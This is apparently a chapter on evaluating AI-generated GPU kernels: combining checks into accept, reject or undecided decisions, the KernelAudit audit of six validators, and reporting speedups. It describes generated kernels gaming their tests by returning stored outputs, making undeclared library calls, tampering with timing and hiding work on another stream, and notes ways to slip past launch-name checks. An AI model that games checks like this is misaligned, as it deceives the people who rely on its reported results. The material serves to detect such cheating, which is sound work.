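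## Deciding whether to accept a kernel

An evaluator has to combine the results of all these checks into one decision about each kernel: accept, reject or undecided. A kernel is undecided when a check produces no usable evidence, for instance because the reference itself crashes. The old kernel should then stay in place until somebody gets the missing evidence.

### Which results end the process

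A reproducible wrong result on one valid input is enough to reject a kernel, however many other tests it passed. Indirect evidence, such as a suspicious name in the source or an implausible speedup, should only trigger a closer look.

A very large speedup can come from an invalid kernel or from a slow reference. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), early kernels for a mixture-of-experts layer had speedups above 1,000 because they returned stored outputs after the first run. One of Shui and colleagues' contest kernels was 21,078 times as fast as the PyTorch reference because that reference was extremely slow, but only 13.7 times as fast as the contest's baseline. Rejecting every speedup above 1,000 would have removed this kernel along with the ones that returned stored outputs.

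A failure should also count against the candidate only if the candidate caused it. In *KernelMutate*, Li and colleagues count a failure when the candidate doesn't load or raises an error on an input that the reference handled. They record the case as inconclusive if the reference fails, memory runs out during the run or the time limit expires. A contract that limits memory use could reasonably treat running out of memory as a failure.

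The table lists the checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Reject if | Look closer if |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the kernel and scan its source | It doesn't compile in the agreed environment | The source has a forbidden call or a branch for particular sizes |
| Compare outputs on ordinary and unusual valid inputs | An error clearly exceeds the derived tolerance | An error is just above the tolerance |
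| Run again with marker values in the output buffer | Part of the output stays unwritten | The last digits vary between runs |
| Time it against the baseline | The speedup is clearly below the required minimum | The time is below the speed-of-light bound |
| Test held-out configurations | A result within the contract is wrong | The speedup disappears at some sizes |
| Have a model and a person read the code | A test confirms their suspicion | The model flags the code |
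| Run it inside the real program | The program crashes or its answers get worse | The program gains less than expected |

If a kernel must pass every check, the order of the checks affects only how long checking takes. Suppose a 2-second check rejects 20% of candidates and a 60-second check rejects 40%, independently of each other. Running the short check first takes 50 seconds per candidate on average, and running the long one first takes 61. A good order starts with the checks that reject the most candidates per second.

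Shui and colleagues used a staged process of this kind. They compared each candidate with the current baseline on two or three representative workloads, then ran the promising ones on all workloads. Every round ended in a decision to archive, promote or reject, with the measurements attached.

Their process still let through a faulty kernel that selects the highest-scoring entries from a list. The kernel passed the harness's three random trials per workload. After the team submitted it, a longer test on one workload found 3 failures in 200 trials. At that failure rate, three trials would find the fault only 4% of the time, while 200 would find it 95% of the time. The failures tend to occur when two scores nearly tie at the cut-off, so that a small rounding error changes the selection. An older version of the kernel passed all 1,206 trials. The team kept three trials for the search and added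 a long test for suspicious cases before release.

### KernelAudit: six validators and 716 candidates

*KernelAudit*, in which Li and colleagues audited six validators, also allows for undecided cases. A candidate fails if it fails a check on its outputs, its use of libraries or its timing. It passes only if it passes all three checks, and otherwise it is undecided.

The 716 candidates come from seven collections. Two of these pair the same production kernels from TritonBench-G, a benchmark for Triton code, with different references.

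| Collection | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1, generated | 2 | 148 | 91 |
| AI CUDA Engineer, generated | 94 | 120 | 15 |
| KernelBenchX, generated | 23 | 32 | 8 |
| TritonBench-G, new references | 36 | 21 | 32 |
| TritonBench-G, original references | 8 | 17 | 1 |
| Controls built to call cuDNN or cuBLAS | 4 | 56 | 0 |
| robust-kbench, handwritten | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 172 | 397 | 147 |

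All six validators compare outputs on five random inputs. Two also look for library calls. CUDA-Agent blocks certain PyTorch functions while the candidate runs, and MusaCoder scans the source. A third, DeepReinforce, adds timing checks.

Depending on the validator, 51.7% to 66.9% of the accepted candidates that the audit could decide were false accepts, meaning they failed the audit. The validators falsely rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the 172 candidates that passed it.

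These rates depend on the mix of collections, so they don't apply to generated kernels in general. Of the candidates that KernelBench's validator accepted, all 117 decided ones from CUDA-L1 failed the audit, but only one of eight from TritonBench-G with its original references did. The 60 controls are only a small part of the reason, since the false-accept range is still 49.7% to 63.8% without them and the handwritten kernels.

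The number of kernels that fail also depends on the rules they must follow. Li and colleagues required candidates to do the core computation themselves, and on the two largest collections, 85% of the failed candidates had broken the rule on library use. The original prompts for these collections contained no general ban on libraries. Zhang and colleagues confirmed only 4 hacks among 453 fast kernels, partly because they looked for shortcuts fitted to the tests and didn't treat every library call as a violation.

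The audit found no timing violations, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the audit missed the one control that hid its work on another stream. It did catch both controls that tampered with the clock.

### What human reviewers made of the verdicts

Two people reviewed 120 of the candidates without seeing the audit's or the validators' verdicts, and a third person settled the 29 cases where they disagreed.

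| Audit verdict | Reviewers found a defect | Reviewers found none | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3 | 44 | 0 |
| Fail | 40 | 13 | 1 |
| Undecided | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Li and colleagues weighted the sample to represent the whole pool. They estimated that, among the candidates the audit decided, it rejected 96% of the defective ones but passed only 63% of the good ones. They call the agreement high, which fits the 96% better than the 63%.

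Many of the 13 disputed failures arose because the reviewers allowed library calls that the code declared, while the audit did not. One handwritten network layer spends 99.6% of its GPU time in cuBLAS and, according to its description, leaves the matrix products unchanged. The audit failed it, but both reviewers called it clean. By the reviewers' standard, the false-accept rates on the two largest collections fall from 56–71% to 44–52%. The reviewers agreed on library use in only 80% of cases, so a contract should specify whether declaring a library call makes it acceptable.

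The bottom row shows why "undecided" needs its own category. Of those 19 candidates, at least eight were defective and at least eight were good, so accepting or rejecting them all would have meant at least eight wrong decisions.

### Checking library use without a trace

KernelAudit's test for forbidden library use needs more than outputs and timings. It records which PyTorch operations the candidate calls and estimates how much of the work each one does. It then reruns the candidate with the results of the suspicious operations replaced by random noise. If the final output changes, the candidate depended on those operations. The audit uses launch traces only to find library calls made directly from compiled code.

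The noise test alone produced 299 of the 313 findings of forbidden library use. Launch tracing alone produced 6, and both methods detected the other 8. An evaluator who controls the Python process but has no profiler could therefore have reproduced 98% of these findings. That share would probably fall if models learned to call cuBLAS directly from compiled code.

The names of launched kernels can also mislead. The check in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) flags a candidate only if every kernel it launches comes from a library. A candidate could escape this check by adding one trivial kernel of its own, though a language model also reviews the code.

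Simpler substitutes miss more. CUDA-Agent's validator blocks one family of Python functions, and it accepted 55 of the 56 failed controls. MusaCoder's validator scans the source code in a way that suits how the controls call their libraries, so it accepted only one of the 56. But of the 120 failed candidates from the AI CUDA Engineer, MusaCoder's validator accepted 98 and CUDA-Agent's accepted 97.

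An evaluator who sees only outputs and times can't determine whether a kernel calls a library such as cuBLAS. *Hawkeye* (2026) suggests a possible clue. It finds the order in which a GPU's Tensor Cores add numbers by using matrices whose products cancel in some groupings but not others. If a candidate's results on such matrices matched cuBLAS's bit for bit, the candidate might be calling cuBLAS, but a custom kernel that adds the numbers in the same order would match too. *Hawkeye* also aims to reproduce GPU results, not to detect library calls.

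The softmax candidate that calls PyTorch's own softmax would therefore remain undecided under a contract that forbids such calls. If the user only wants a fast and correct softmax, dropping that rule is simpler.

### Safer picks on fewer tasks

Li and colleagues also compared the validators as gates for choosing a kernel. They took 232 tasks with five candidates each, used each gate to pick at most one candidate per task, and had people label the picks. The label "unsafe" covers undeclared library use as well as wrong results.

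| Gate | Tasks with a pick | Unsafe picks | Unsafe share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 62 (26.7%) | 1 or 2 | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| CUDA-Agent | 93 (40.1%) | 14 | 15.1% |
| MusaCoder | 167 (72.0%) | 50 | 29.9% |
| DeepReinforce | 171 (73.7%) | 52 | 30.4% |
| robust-kbench | 173 (74.6%) | 70 | 40.5% |
| KernelBench | 183 (78.9%) | 64 | 35.0% |
| KernelGYM | 210 (90.5%) | 73 | 34.8% |

The audit's count is uncertain because nobody had labelled one of its picks.

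The audit is a better gate than CUDA-Agent's if an unsafe pick does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a safe pick does good. CUDA-Agent made 79 picks that reviewers didn't label unsafe, 19 more than the audit's 60, but it also made 12 or 13 more unsafe picks. The benefit of a safe pick may be small, since only six of the audit's picks had a reliable speedup above 1.

The audit left 789 of the 1,160 candidates undecided and failed only 187, but strict checking doesn't have to leave so many undecided. For 956 candidates, the team relied on older records from a test run that lacked some of the current checks. Fresh and complete tests would probably decide more of them.

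### A thousand candidates

The share of accepted kernels that are bad depends on how many candidates were bad to begin with. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are bad, and a check rejects 90% of the bad kernels and 5% of the good ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bad kernels | 5 | 45 |
| 950 good kernels | 902.5 | 47.5 |

About 0.6% of the accepted kernels are bad (5 of 907.5). About half of the rejected kernels are good, so they may be worth rechecking. If half of the candidates had been bad, 9.5% of the kernels accepted by the same check would be bad.

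Real checks can be much weaker. In KernelAudit, KernelBench's validator accepted 298 of the 397 failed candidates and rejected 17 of the 172 that passed. At those rates, 4.2% of the accepted kernels in this example would be bad, only slightly less than the 5% before checking.

At a 0.6% error rate, accepting a kernel is worthwhile on average unless the harm from a bad one is more than about 180 times the benefit of a good one. At 4.2%, the limit is about 23 times. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes a similar calculation for ordinary code and finds that if wrong answers do enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero, which for kernels means keeping the existing one.

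Generating more candidates doesn't solve this problem. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) shows mathematically that, for a single task and model, a randomly chosen accepted answer is as likely to be correct after ten attempts as after ten thousand. More attempts only raise the chance that at least one answer passes.

The catch rate can also change with the model that writes the code. Iyengar found that the standard tests in a benchmark of short Python programs accepted 1.5% of wrong answers from the old model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. An evaluator should measure the catch rate again after switching models.

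### Picking the fastest survivor

The 0.6% applies to a kernel picked at random from those that passed, but users usually want the fastest. A kernel that skips work may be faster than any honest one. Suppose every bad kernel that gets through looks faster than every good one. The pick is then bad whenever at least one bad kernel gets through. Each candidate has a 0.5% chance of being bad and getting through (5% times 10%), so with n candidates the chance of a bad pick is

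1 − 0.995ⁿ

This is about 5% for 10 candidates, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000.

Few faults make a kernel faster than all the good ones. If only a fifth of the bad kernels are that fast and the rest never win, the chance that the fastest of 100 candidates is bad is about 10%. If bad kernels tend to be slow, picking the fastest helps. Iyengar's general result is that the share of correct answers among the highest scores matters, not the average share, and that only measuring can show which is larger.

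KernelAudit provides little evidence on whether choosing the fastest accepted candidate is safer than choosing the first. Choosing the fastest lowered the share of tasks with an unsafe pick, as judged by the audit, by an average of 1.7 percentage points across the six validators. But only 68 of the 1,160 candidates had a usable speedup, so the two rules mostly picked the same kernel.

The evaluator can reduce the risk by running the slowest and strictest checks on only the winning kernel. If that kernel fails, the evaluator should run the same checks on the runner-up.

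### Checks that miss the same kernels

If a second check also catches 90% of bad kernels and its errors are independent of the first one's, only 1% of bad kernels pass both, and the bad share among the accepted kernels falls from 0.6% to 0.06%. If the second check misses exactly the same kernels as the first, all five bad kernels still pass, and the bad share rises slightly because the second check also rejects some good kernels.

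Checks for the same property often miss the same kernels. In KernelAudit, KernelGYM accepted all 203 failed candidates that CUDA-Agent accepted, so running both would have caught nothing that CUDA-Agent missed. Both compare five random outputs with a tolerance of 0.01. Adding MusaCoder's source scan would have helped a little. Excluding controls and handwritten kernels, MusaCoder rejected 17 of the 146 failed candidates that CUDA-Agent missed. If the two checks' errors had been independent, it would have rejected about 74.

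Planted faults can also get past several tests, and wrong answers can get past several language-model judges. Du and colleagues found 643 faults that passed KernelBench's original test, KernelBench-Verified's rescaled inputs and a fuzzer, about half of the faults the original test missed. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking a majority of nine votes instead of a single vote raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%.

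A new check helps most when it tests a property that the existing checks don't. Shah and Shrestha's verifier and KernelGuard both combine parts that test different properties. To estimate how much a new check adds, the evaluator can run it on bad kernels that the existing checks accepted.

### What to report with a speedup

A speedup means little without the conditions behind it. For a softmax kernel, a complete report could be as short as this invented one:

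| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Contract | Finite fp32 inputs, 4,096 by 4,096; no library computation; empty cache before each run |
| Baseline | PyTorch's fused softmax on the same GPU and software, 80 microseconds; candidate 71 |
| Configurations | One shape, 12 input distributions, four of them unseen by the model |
| Noise | Speedup 1.13, interval 1.11 to 1.15; baseline against itself 0.98 to 1.02 |
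| Failures | 22 of 60 candidates returned wrong values, 9 didn't compile |
| Undecided | 4 candidates timed out; for the winner, only a source scan covers library use |
| Candidates tried | 60, with the winner timed again on fresh runs |

Agarwal and colleagues come close to this standard. They use a strict baseline, name the four tasks they excluded, and give their rates over the remaining 56. They also report generating 874 kernels and evaluating 879, and they rechecked every claimed speedup in a separate process.

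A report should break down failures by the kind of input that caused them. Many kernels in *KernelMutate*, for example, failed only on 16-bit inputs, which matters only if the contract covers those formats. The report should also confirm that the kernel ran during the tests. One published candidate in that study contained a custom CUDA kernel, but its main function called only PyTorch layers, so passing the tests was no evidence that the custom kernel was correct.

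The number of candidates tried helps a reader judge whether to believe a pass. In mathematical reasoning tasks, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that the more attempts a model needed before one passed, the more likely that pass was false. The check from the example above would have the same problem. If 95% of candidates are good, about nine in ten pass, and 0.6% of those that pass are bad. If only 5% are good, about one in seven candidates pass, and two thirds of those are bad.
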